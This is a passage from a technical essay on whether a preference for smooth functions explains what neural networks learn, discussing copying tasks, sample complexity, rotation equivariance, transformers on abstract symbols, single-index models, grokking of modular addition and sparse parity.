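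One of Xu and colleagues' experiments is harder to reconcile with a bias against curvature. They restricted some of the inputs to positive or negative values. Such data can still determine a linear target, which is then the only fit without curvature. Yet the networks made large errors outside the training range.

### Better evidence from the same task

Copying also provides a stronger objection to smoothness than Skalse's example, because it concerns inputs between the training examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a seven-layer fully connected network to copy 100 handwritten digits, then repeatedly fed its outputs back in as inputs. This turned almost every new digit into one of the training images, which implies that the network shrinks small differences around each training image instead of preserving them. A 14-layer network trained to copy 20 digits turned an arbitrary image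 into a training image in one step.

For example, if there are two training examples on a line, at −1 and 1, any function that copies both has an average slope of exactly 1 between them. If its slope is below 1 at both examples, it must be above 1 somewhere in between. Its Lipschitz constant and its average squared slope over the interval are then greater than 1, and its curvature is greater than zero. The identity has a slope of 1 everywhere and no curvature, so it is smoother by all three measures. The function with lower slopes at the examples is smoother only if smoothness is measured as gradient energy at the training examples alone.

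These networks therefore learned something rougher than the identity in a region where a smoothness bias should have helped. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that a function can shrink differences around every example and still be as close to the identity as one likes. But the network that turned every input into one of 20 digits was not close to the identity, and its output must change abruptly wherever it switches from one digit to another.

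### Short programs

Skalse brought up the identity function to show that a short program does not guarantee a large volume. Networks' failure to learn it does count against the idea that they favour the shortest program that fits the data. In Python, the rule that returns a number unchanged is `x`. The rule that copies even numbers but sets the last bit of odd numbers to 0 is `x&-2`, which is three characters longer. Fully connected networks do not find the shorter rule, which gets the odd numbers right.

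A gap of three characters is small, and it could disappear in another programming language. Training a network to copy a single picture of a 7 is a clearer test. A program that always returns the 7 has to contain the picture, while a program that returns its input does not. The constant function therefore needs a longer program than the identity, but it is smoother, with a gradient energy of 0 compared with 784 for the identity. The deep fully connected networks learned the constant, which gradient energy predicts and program length does not. Neither measure explains why shallow convolutional networks learned something close to the identity from the same picture.

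### What is left of the argument

A smoothness bias does not always lead a network to learn a smooth target, but it does if the target is the smoothest function that fits the data. Skalse's example would count against the bias only if the identity were the smoothest fit. For the last bit of even numbers it is not, because a constant also fits and is smoother by gradient energy and by sensitivity. Curvature does not distinguish the two, since both are linear. Fully connected networks do fail to learn the identity from data that leave out some directions, but not from every kind of data. The example therefore refutes the idea that one can predict from a function's smoothness alone whether a network will learn it, but it does not refute a smoothness bias.

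The identity function has a short program and is smooth, yet Skalse thought it had a small volume. He may have meant only that neither property is enough to make a function easy for a network to learn, and the calculations support that claim.

They also suggest why smoothness would not give the identity a large volume. There are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, functions from ten bits to ten bits in which each output copies one of the inputs or its opposite, and every output of these functions has a sensitivity of 1. The identity is one of them. Its program is unusually short, but its average sensitivity is the same as that of the others. Mitchell and Bowers observe that the identity is also an unexceptional mapping among many for a fully connected network.

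## Smooth functions that take many examples to learn

A fully connected network can learn the identity function from about twice as many examples as it has inputs, if the training data vary in every direction. Other smooth functions need far more examples, sometimes more than anyone could collect. The reason can be the number of inputs, a symmetry in how fully connected networks train, or a training signal that is very weak at the start.

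### The number of inputs

Suppose a learner knows only that the slope of its target function never exceeds 1. The inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and each training answer contains random noise of about size 1. If the cube is divided into cells with sides of length 0.1, the function can rise or dip by about 0.1 within each cell, and its behaviour in one cell is little help in predicting its behaviour in the next. To predict the function more closely than that, the learner needs about 100 examples in every cell, because averaging 100 noisy answers reduces the noise to 0.1, which is just enough to tell a rise from a dip. Two inputs give 100 cells, so the learner needs about 10,000 examples, while ten inputs give ten billion cells and require about a trillion examples.

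A classical result in statistics covers the general case. If a function has s bounded derivatives and d inputs, the best squared error that any method can guarantee from n examples shrinks as

n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The table applies this to s = 1, ignoring constant factors.

| Inputs | Squared error shrinks as | Examples for a squared error of 0.01 | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
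| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 | 4 times as much |
| 10 | n^(−1/6) | 10^12 | 64 times as much |
| 100 | n^(−1/51) | 10^102 | 2 × 10^15 times as much |

Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Noise is only a small part of the problem, since even one example in each cell would take 10^100 examples for 100 inputs. More smoothness helps, but a function of 100 inputs needs 50 bounded derivatives to be learned at the same rate as a function of two inputs with one.

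The guarantee must hold for the hardest function of the given smoothness, and most functions of interest are easier. For example, a linear function of 100 inputs can also have a slope below 1, but a learner that considers only linear functions can determine it from 101 noiseless examples. The curse of dimensionality therefore applies to a learner that assumes only smoothness. Image classifiers do well on pictures with thousands of pixels after training on only 50,000 of them. Either they rely on more than smoothness, or the pictures occupy such a small part of the input space that the effective number of dimensions is low.

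Very wide networks whose weights barely move behave like kernel methods, and the number of examples they need depends on the degree of the target. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that, with between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples of dimension d, these networks can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. A polynomial of degree k therefore takes about d^k examples. For images of 784 pixels, that is roughly 800 examples for degree 1, 615,000 for degree 2 and 482 million for degree 3.

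The kernels in this theorem depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so no pixel counts more than any other. An image of 784 pixels has about 307,000 products of two different pixels. The method has to estimate a coefficient for each product, even if the target is just x₁x₂.

Gradient energy ranks these functions correctly but badly understates how much they differ in the number of examples needed to learn them. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, x₁ has gradient energy 1, x₁x₂ has 2, and a product of k different inputs has k, while all of them have variance 1. Each extra factor adds only 1 to the gradient energy but multiplies the number of examples needed by d.

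A small network would have this problem even with unlimited data. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that, for d-dimensional inputs, a network that trains only its last layer needs more than d^ℓ hidden units to fit a polynomial of degree ℓ. If the first layer is also trained but the weights move only slightly, the same number of units can fit a polynomial one degree higher.

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, review earlier work on kernels built from convolutions, which found that small filters change the exponent in the rate at which error falls as examples are added, because the patch size replaces d. Weight sharing, which treats all positions alike, only divides the number of examples needed by roughly the number of positions. Dividing 10^102 examples by 784 still leaves about 10^99.

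### Learning every rotation at once

The bound on polynomials covers only kernel methods. Ordinary networks can learn from fewer examples because their weights move further during training. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, found a limit that holds for fully connected networks of any depth and width.

Training a network by gradient descent has a rotational symmetry. Each unit in the first layer receives only a weighted sum w · x of the inputs. If we apply the same rotation to every input and to the starting weights of every first-layer unit, the sums stay the same, and so do the outputs and the errors. A step of gradient descent adds a multiple of x to w, so the weights remain rotated copies of what they would have been. After training, the network gives the same answers to the rotated test inputs as a network trained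 without the rotation gives to the originals.

If the starting weights come from a normal distribution, rotating them doesn't change their distribution. So even if the weights aren't rotated, the network does equally well on the original and rotated data, on average over random starts. Learners with this property are called rotation-equivariant. In 784 dimensions, a rotation can mix every pixel with every other, making digits look like static. A fully connected network learns to recognise these digits as well as the originals, but a convolutional network does not.

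Li and colleagues use a simple task to show how this increases the number of examples needed. Each input has d entries, all 0 except one that is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sign of that entry. After fewer than d/2 examples, at least half the positions have never held a nonzero entry. If a new input has a 1 in one of those positions, reflecting that axis turns the 1 into −1 but leaves the training set unchanged (reflections count as rotations here). The network is therefore equally likely to answer 1 for the original input and for its reflection, although the correct answers are opposite. On average, it gets half of these inputs wrong, and so at least a quarter of all new inputs.

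The answer in this task is the sign of the sum of the entries. A network that shares one weight across all positions could learn it from one example.

The main theorem concerns 2d inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The correct answer says whether the sum of squares of the first d inputs is larger than that of the last d. A rotation-equivariant learner has to be able to learn every rotated version of this task. With two inputs, rotating u² − v² by 45 degrees turns it into 2uv. With 2d inputs, the rotated versions include every function of the form

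sign( aᵀUb ),

where a and b are the two halves of the input and U is any rotation of d dimensions. A rotation of 1,000 dimensions has 499,500 free numbers. Each training answer supplies at most one bit of information about them, so the number of examples must grow as d². A suitable convolutional network squares each input, adds up each half and has only to learn which half counts as positive. The number of examples it needs does not depend on d.

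The comparison favors the convolutional network, because its design already marks where one half ends and the other begins. Its guarantee also applies only to the best fit to the data, though Li and colleagues show that gradient descent on the second layer can find such a fit.

In a version with numerical answers, the target is a weighted sum of squares, Σαᵢxᵢ², with unknown weights αᵢ. With 784 inputs, a rotation-equivariant learner needs at least 277,653 examples to reduce its squared error to a tenth of the target's average squared value, while a convolutional network needs at most 784 examples.

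In experiments, networks had to decide which of two colour channels in a 32 by 32 pixel image had the larger sum of squared pixel values. Convolutional networks consistently beat fully connected ones on random noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs. The fully connected networks had thousands of units per hidden layer, while the convolutional ones had ten channels.

A learner that always chooses the smoothest fit, by minimising either the Lipschitz constant or the gradient energy, also needs on the order of d² examples for this task because it is rotation-equivariant. Rotation preserves distances, so a function and its rotated copy have the same Lipschitz constant, and the same gradient energy on correspondingly rotated data. A preference for this kind of smoothness therefore cannot explain why a convolutional network succeeds with a handful of examples.

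Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, is not rotation-equivariant, but it still treats the inputs as interchangeable, so shuffling the pixels makes no difference. Li and colleagues give a task that is hard for any such method. Each image is a row of d pixels, all black except for two white ones, and the task is to determine whether the white pixels are next to each other or have one pixel between them. If pixels 8 and 9 were black throughout training, swapping them changes no training image, but it turns the adjacent pair 7 and 8 into the separated pair 7 and 9. Training therefore gives the network no basis for labelling the two images differently. A network trained this way needs at least d/10 examples to get three quarters of new images right, while a convolutional network trained on a dozen has a 99.9 per cent chance of making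 no errors.

Researchers have since tried to separate the effects of small filters and shared weights. A locally connected network has small filters like a convolutional one, but uses different weights at each position. Mori and Weber compared the two on targets that a convolutional network had produced. When the P positions in the input were uncorrelated, both networks followed exactly the same course of learning, except that the locally connected one needed P times as many examples. That agrees with *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024), which found a gap of a factor of about the number of patches when only one patch carried the signal.

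However, neighbouring parts of a photograph are correlated, which can reduce the advantage. When Mori and Weber trained both networks on noisy answers with the same step size, the convolutional network ended up with a larger error than the locally connected one. When they tuned the step size for each network, the locally connected one did better in short runs and the convolutional one did better in long runs.

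Sharing weights may also help for reasons unrelated to symmetry. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) derives similar error bounds for some forms of weight sharing that do not match any symmetry of the task. Real images may also be easier for fully connected networks than Li and colleagues' theorem suggests, because the theorem uses inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction, whereas photographs contain clues about which pixels are neighbours. Mori and Weber mention experiments in which fully connected networks developed localised filters because of the statistics of their inputs.

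### What rotation implies for copying

Li and colleagues consider classification and single numerical outputs, but a short calculation extends their argument to copying images. Split a new image into x∥, the part that is a weighted sum of training images, and x⊥, the part at right angles to all of them. Reversing x⊥ is a reflection that leaves the training inputs alone. The network's output p must therefore have the same distribution for x∥ + x⊥ and x∥ − x⊥, although the correct outputs differ by 2x⊥. The expected squared error, averaged over the two images, is

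E‖p − x∥‖² + ‖x⊥‖² ≥ ‖x⊥‖².

Equality holds only if the network returns x∥, the projection that minimises gradient energy among linear maps. So a fully connected network trained by plain gradient descent cannot do better than the projection on average, whatever its depth, width or activation function. With 784 independent random pixels and 392 training images, its squared error on a typical new image is at least half the image's squared size.

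A similar limit holds when each word has its own input and output, as in Marcus's "a blicket is a" test. Suppose m words never appear in training. Swapping the inputs of any two of them leaves the training data unchanged, so the network is equally likely to produce any given word whichever of the m it receives. Averaged over these m words, it can be right at most 1/m of the time. Using Adam doesn't help, but sharing weights across positions does, as it did for Mitchell and Bowers's missing bit.

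### Transformers and unfamiliar symbols

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studied whether transformers escape this limit. In one task, the network sees two symbols and must answer 1 if they are the same and −1 if they differ. The training examples might be AA, BB, AB and BA, and the test examples CC and CD. In a fully connected network, each symbol has a separate input for each position. Swapping the second-position inputs for C and D turns CC into CD without changing any training example, so the network cannot answer both correctly. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that this failure persists with any amount of training data, using either stochastic gradient descent or Adam.

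A transformer represents each symbol by the same list of numbers, called an embedding, at every position. Attention compares these embeddings between positions, and the two in CC match whether or not C has appeared before. The researchers proved that a simplified one-layer transformer in which only the last layer learns can learn any task of this kind if it is wide enough and has enough examples and enough variety in the symbols. One part of the error bound shrinks as the number of examples grows, and another shrinks as each symbol becomes rarer, so adding more examples of the same few symbols isn't enough.

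Copying is harder, because the correct output may be a symbol that was never the right answer in training. Suppose the network learns to return A for A, B for B and C for C, and then receives D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that if the network is a single attention layer and the embeddings are long, early training makes almost no progress on D. Gradient descent changes the layer's weights only in directions that the embeddings of A, B and C span. Long embeddings have many dimensions, so the random embedding of D is almost at right angles to all of them, and making the embeddings longer makes the problem worse. Unseen directions like this also made linear networks return noise for unfamiliar images.

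The remedy adds one learned number, b, to each attention head, a unit that gathers information from other positions. The head multiplies what it gathers by a matrix M before passing it on, and the researchers replaced M with M + bI, where I is the identity matrix. Training on A, B and C can now raise b, which also helps the network copy D, so it no longer has to learn copying separately for each direction.

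A residual connection uses the same idea. It adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + g(x) and copies its input whenever g returns zero. In the earlier two-pixel example, a one-layer linear network trained to copy (1, 0) turned (3, 1) into (2.8, 0.1). With a residual connection and the same starting weights, it returns (2.8, 1.1). If its weights started at zero, it would copy every image exactly before any training.

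This change doesn't make the identity function any smoother. The connection helps because it ties each output to the corresponding input, so rotating the inputs alone now changes what the network computes. It can also hurt, because if the same network learned to turn (1, 0) into (−1, 0), it would still roughly copy the second pixel instead of reversing it.

To answer print("dog") with "dog", a transformer has to move the word to another position, and the term bI lets attention do that. Boix-Adserà and colleagues point out that bI differs from an ordinary residual connection, which carries a symbol forward at its own position.

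The researchers also added a second number per head that helps attention detect matching symbols. On tasks with abstract symbols, their changes cut the training data needed by a factor of about ten. Adding both numbers to every head of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, added 288 parameters to its 117 million. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection of Wikipedia articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Some heads in the ordinary pretrained GPT-2 already had weights resembling a multiple of the identity matrix, so a transformer can apparently learn some of this ability from text.

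### A weak signal at the start

Some smooth functions are hard to learn even when the training inputs cover every direction evenly. In a single-index model, the answer depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, y = g(θ · x), where θ is an unknown direction of length 1. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables. A unit in the network starts with a random direction w, and training has to raise its overlap with θ, m = w · θ, to nearly 1. With d inputs, the overlap typically starts at about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for 784 inputs.

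How strongly the data pull w towards θ depends on g. For normally distributed inputs, one can write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin

t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t.

The Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, and they serve the same purpose as waves in Fourier analysis. The information exponent k is the lowest degree among the nonconstant Hermite polynomials in g's expansion. Near the start, the pull is proportional to m^(k−1), where m is the overlap. The pull doesn't depend on the overlap if k is 1, but it is only about 1/d if k is 3, because m starts at about 1/√d.

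With step size η, the overlap takes about 1/(η m^(k−2)) steps to grow substantially, which is d^((k−2)/2)/η. Larger steps would shorten this, but each step is noisy because it uses a single example, so the original analysis limits η to about d^(−k/2). With that limit, the overlap takes d^(k−1) steps to grow. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous et al., 2020) proves upper and lower bounds of this form for training that uses each example once. If k is 1 or 2, training takes about d steps, apart from logarithmic factors.

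The exponents for most of the functions below come from *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026).

| g(t) | Information exponent | Rough number of examples for 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| t, or a ReLU | 1 | 800 |
| t², or the absolute value of t | 2 | 800, times a logarithmic factor |
| t³ − 3t | 3 | 615,000 |
| t² e^(−t²) | 4 | 482 million |

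Smoothness predicts these numbers poorly. A function that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero has an infinite Lipschitz constant but an information exponent of 1, so its direction is much easier to find than that of the smooth cubic t³ − 3t. The cubic t³ also has exponent 1, because it equals (t³ − 3t) + 3t. The two cubics have the same second derivative everywhere. When both are scaled to variance 1, their gradient energies are 1.8 for t³ and 3 for t³ − 3t, yet t³ − 3t takes hundreds of times as many examples to learn.

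Each output of the identity function is one of the inputs, with exponent 1, so a weak signal does not explain why networks fail to copy their inputs.

The requirement of d^(k−1) examples applies to a particular training method, and other methods can need fewer. In *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) average the loss over a neighbourhood of the current weights, which reduces the requirement to d^(k/2). For k = 4 and d = 784 inputs, that means about 615,000 examples instead of 482 million.

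Transforming the answers before training can reduce the number of examples needed even further. If g(t) is t³ − 3t, cubing every answer produces a function that has a component proportional to t, so its exponent is 1. The generative exponent is the smallest exponent that any such transformation can achieve. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives its value for polynomials as 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. So with a suitable transformation, about d examples are enough to learn any polynomial of one weighted sum, ignoring logarithmic factors.

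Training on the same example twice can have this effect without anyone changing the answers. The first step moves w by an amount proportional to yx, which shifts the unit's weighted sum on that example in proportion to y. The second correction therefore depends on y² and higher powers as well as on y. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proved that a two-layer network trained this way needs a number of examples governed by the generative exponent.

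The older bound still holds for ordinary training with fresh examples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extends it to two-layer networks trained with standard stochastic gradient descent. The original proof used small steps and rescaled the weights to length 1 after each one. According to *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024), the same power of d appears when the answer depends on several hidden directions and the exponent is at least 3.

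### Fast waves and lattice problems

For some functions of a single weighted sum, even reusing data is unlikely to help. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied the wave

f(x) = cos(2πγ w · x),

where w is an unknown direction of length 1 and γ is the frequency. They consider frequencies of at least 2√d. With 100 inputs, that is 20 cycles per unit of distance, and the slope reaches 126, so the wave is smooth only in the sense of having derivatives of every order.

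A network with one hidden layer can approximate this wave well, and an exponential-time search could find w from only slightly more than d examples. The information exponent is only 2, but it depends only on which component comes first, regardless of that component's size. At the lowest of these frequencies, the degree-2 component has size roughly e^(−79d), so a network has no realistic chance of detecting it.

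Song and colleagues proved that the difficulty goes beyond gradient descent. A lattice is the set of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors, and much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of finding very short vectors in a lattice. Any polynomial-time algorithm that could predict the wave better than chance from slightly noisy answers would yield a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in any lattice.

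This result depends on the noise. When the noise is exponentially small, Song and colleagues' own algorithm finds w in polynomial time from d + 1 examples, using a classic lattice reduction method instead of gradient descent.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm exploits special algebraic structure that makes some lattices convenient for cryptography. Song and colleagues' theorem is about arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that Anthropic's other results strengthen the theoretical case for relying on them. Even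 on the structured lattices, the new algorithm takes slightly more than polynomial time.

A separate line of attack from the same month might apply more broadly. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition that Smart prompted ChatGPT to write, derives attacks that take less than exponential time and discusses extending them to unstructured problems and to lattices in general. The derivation assumes a theorem from other recent preprints. Song and colleagues' result assumes only that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm exists, so a subexponential attack would not contradict it.

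## Functions that are not smooth and are learned anyway

Networks can also learn functions that a bias toward smoothness would not favor. Modular addition is the best-studied case. Modulo 113, the sum of 56 and 56 is 112 but the sum of 56 and 57 is 0, so raising one input by 1 lowers the output by 112.

In most experiments, the network receives each number as a separate symbol in a one-hot encoding, so 56 is no closer to 57 than to 3. This hides the drop from 112 to 0, but it also removes any help from smoothness. In the full table of sums, changing either number always changes the answer. Parity, which is addition of bits modulo 2, has the same property. A learner biased toward few changes would fill gaps in the table by repeating answers along a row, and every repeated answer would be wrong.

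### Generalising after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of such a table and tested them on the rest. In one run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all the training cases right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly everything right.

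In another task, composing permutations of five objects, the networks trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table. Removing one per cent of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent.

How rough a rule looks in numerical order seems to have little effect on how easily a network learns it. Multiplying 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by 50 modulo 97 gives 50, 3, 53, 6 and 56, whereas adding 50 gives 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55. But for a network that receives numbers as symbols, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, because every nonzero number is a power of 5 modulo 97 and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Division and subtraction correspond in the same way, and Power and colleagues found that networks needed about the same amount of data to learn each.

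The networks failed to learn some other rules. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised the training set but did not generalise within the allotted 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

### The trigonometric solution

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one network gets its answers. It was a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. It turns each number a into a position on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. It then combines the positions of a and b using

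cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The network adds the two angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the network never has to subtract 113. It then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

One circle is enough in principle, but it leaves almost no margin for error. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on some circles scores much lower on others.

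To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies a similar test modulo 31. A trigonometric function fitted only to the networks' outputs on the training pairs gave the right answer for all the remaining pairs.

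Networks with other architectures learn related solutions. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 23. The weights of each unit settled into a single wave, and together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies. Each unit's final frequency depends on its random starting weights. It tends to be a frequency that is strong at the start and whose waves in the two layers are already nearly aligned.

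One-layer transformers use substantially fewer frequencies than fully connected networks, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of periodic features in an image-generating model that does modular addition with pictures.

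Because Nanda and colleagues knew the solution, they could see progress that they could not have seen from test accuracy. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised. From then until about epoch 9,400, it gradually switched from memorisation to the five frequencies on the training pairs, while the error on new pairs stayed high. By epoch 14,000, the memorised part had shrunk and the error on new pairs had dropped suddenly. Effective degree, Zhang and colleagues' measure, also falls late in this kind of training.

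The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, because the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than memorising does. Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or some other regularisation. But Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only cause.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an account of grokking in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient generalising one. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data.

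The existence of a trigonometric solution does not explain why gradient descent finds it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) traces the dominant frequencies to statistics of the training data, in networks trained with some deliberately wrong answers.

### Smooth in learned coordinates

Modular addition is smooth on the network's circles, just as adding hours is on a clock face. But numbers next to each other on a circle are usually not consecutive. At frequency 14, the numbers closest to any given number are 8 above and 8 below it, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn. Power and colleagues had already seen a circular pattern in a network's output weights when they joined each number to the one 8 greater. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that studies regularly find circular arrangements like these, both where numbers enter the network and where answers leave it.

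A defender of smoothness could therefore reply that networks favour functions that are smooth in the coordinates they learn, rather than in the raw input. This reply is too loose to refute, because the last layer of an ordinary network is linear, so every such network computes a smooth function of its final representation, even if it has memorised random answers.

One can test the reply by choosing the coordinates without using the held-out answers, then checking whether a learner with a known preference for smoothness succeeds only in those coordinates. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with a Gaussian kernel, which picks the fit with the smallest norm and so strongly favours low frequencies. On one-hot inputs modulo 61, the kernel fitted the training pairs but got almost none of the held-out pairs right.

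The researchers then transformed the inputs with a matrix made of circulant blocks, in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place. Apart from this pattern, the entries linking the two numbers were random. The same kernel now generalised, although the matrix contained only the cyclic order of the numbers and none of the answers. It also learned multiplication once the numbers were put in order of their exponents. According to the reply, the order suited to multiplication should not help with addition.

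A learner can also find such coordinates from the training data. Mallinar and colleagues alternated between fitting a kernel and rescaling the inputs, using the matrix

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the n training inputs. The rescaling, which uses the square root of G, stretches the directions in which the current fit changes most. The training error was zero in every round. Accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then rose quickly to 100 per cent, and by the end the matrix had circulant blocks. So grokking requires neither a neural network nor gradient descent.

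The diagonal entries of G sum to the gradient energy. When Mallinar and colleagues penalised this sum in neural networks, the networks grokked in cases where they otherwise generalised poorly. This complicates the claim that modular addition is not smooth. No answer repeats within a row of the table, but a network also computes outputs for inputs between the one-hot lists, where the trigonometric solution may change more gradually than a memorised one.

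However, low gradient energy helps only if the learner can change its features. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) points out that infinitely wide networks with fixed features do not grok these tasks. In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) found that after one large training step, a two-layer network behaves like a new kernel that depends on the target and responds more strongly in the target's direction.

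Networks should fail when training cannot lead them to coordinates in which the target is simple. In *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) studied networks that receive a number x as a quantity and must return the fractional part of ax, where a is an unknown whole number below A. They proved that the gradient is nearly the same for every a, with a variance across values of a of at most about 1/√A, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the network. For large a, a network trained on 1,000 examples did no better than always answering ½. The target would be simple in the coordinates cos(2πax) and sin(2πax), but the gradient contains almost no information about which a to use.

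*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) makes this reply more precise. In its simplified model, each layer selects features that have a low-degree correlation with the answer, given the previous layer's output. A relationship that is high-degree in the input can therefore become low-degree in later layers. Learning is efficient only if every stage leaves a detectable correlation of this kind, so a target that networks learned quickly without such correlations would count against the theory.

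Even the right coordinates may not be enough for a network to learn a function. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) compares an existing method with a new one on modular sums of many numbers. When the numbers were given as symbols, the existing method learned nothing from 100,000 examples, while the new one reached 89.1 per cent accuracy on sums of eight numbers modulo 31. When the numbers were given as angles, the new method did better with 100,000 examples than the existing one did with a million.

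For modular addition, then, the evidence supports the reply, but smoothness explains only the last step. The harder part is finding the coordinates.

### Parity on a few bits

In sparse parity, the answer depends on whether an odd number of k relevant input bits are 1. The other n − k bits have no effect, and the learner isn't told which bits are relevant.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on inputs of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. In every setting, there was a step size at which at least a fifth of the runs reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps needed grew as n raised to a power proportional to k.

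In principle, about 20 examples are usually enough to identify the three relevant bits out of 50, because there are 19,600 ways to choose three bits and each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates. The search is difficult because a wrong set of bits predicts the answer correctly exactly half the time, even if two of its three bits are right, so accuracy can't be used to tell whether a guess is close.

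Parities of few bits are easier to learn than parities of many because there are fewer of them, which allows a larger signal in the gradient. If bits and answers are written as −1 and 1, then with a suitable loss each entry of the gradient depends on the target only through the target's correlation with some fixed function g. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of their correlations with g sum to at most the average square of g. If that average is 1, the typical correlation with one of 19,600 parities is at most 1/√19,600, or about 0.007. Averaging over about 20,000 examples is enough to detect a signal of this size.

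If any subset of the 50 bits might be relevant, there are 2⁵⁰ candidates, most of which contain around half of the bits. The typical correlation is then at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, and detecting it would take about 10¹⁵ examples. Parity on all 50 bits is a single known function, so one could choose starting weights that help a network learn it, but ordinary random weights usually don't help.

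For sparse parity, the gradient also indicates which bits matter. Suppose a ReLU unit starts with equal positive weights on 51 bits and the target is x₁x₂. The gradient for the weight of x₁ depends on the target multiplied by x₁, which equals x₂ because x₁² = 1. For an irrelevant bit x₃, it depends on x₁x₂x₃. The unit switches on when most bits are 1, which correlates much more strongly with a single bit than with a product of three. The gradient for each relevant weight is therefore 49 times as large as for each irrelevant one.

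Barak and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind lets gradient descent gradually amplify the relevant bits. This progress is hard to see in the error, which in an idealised network stays at 49 per cent or more for nearly all of training and then falls quickly. They also ran a million trials, and none succeeded very early, as some would have if the network were guessing at random.

Average sensitivity is a poor guide to these results. Parity on three bits out of 51 has an average sensitivity of 3, while a majority vote among all 51 has 5.7. Yet majority is far easier to learn, because each bit on its own is correlated with the answer. Sparse parity is difficult because the three relevant bits are correlated with the answer only when taken together. Once a network has found those bits, only eight cases remain.

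### Steep slopes in trained networks

Networks can also memorise answers that follow no rule, such as random labels, and with enough dimensions a smooth function can do this too. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) describe such a function in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Random points on a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions are almost certainly all at least a distance of 1 apart. A bump centred on each point can therefore be as high as that point's label and fall to zero by the next point. The slopes stay moderate whatever the labels are, so a moderate Lipschitz constant does not show whether a function fits a rule or noise.

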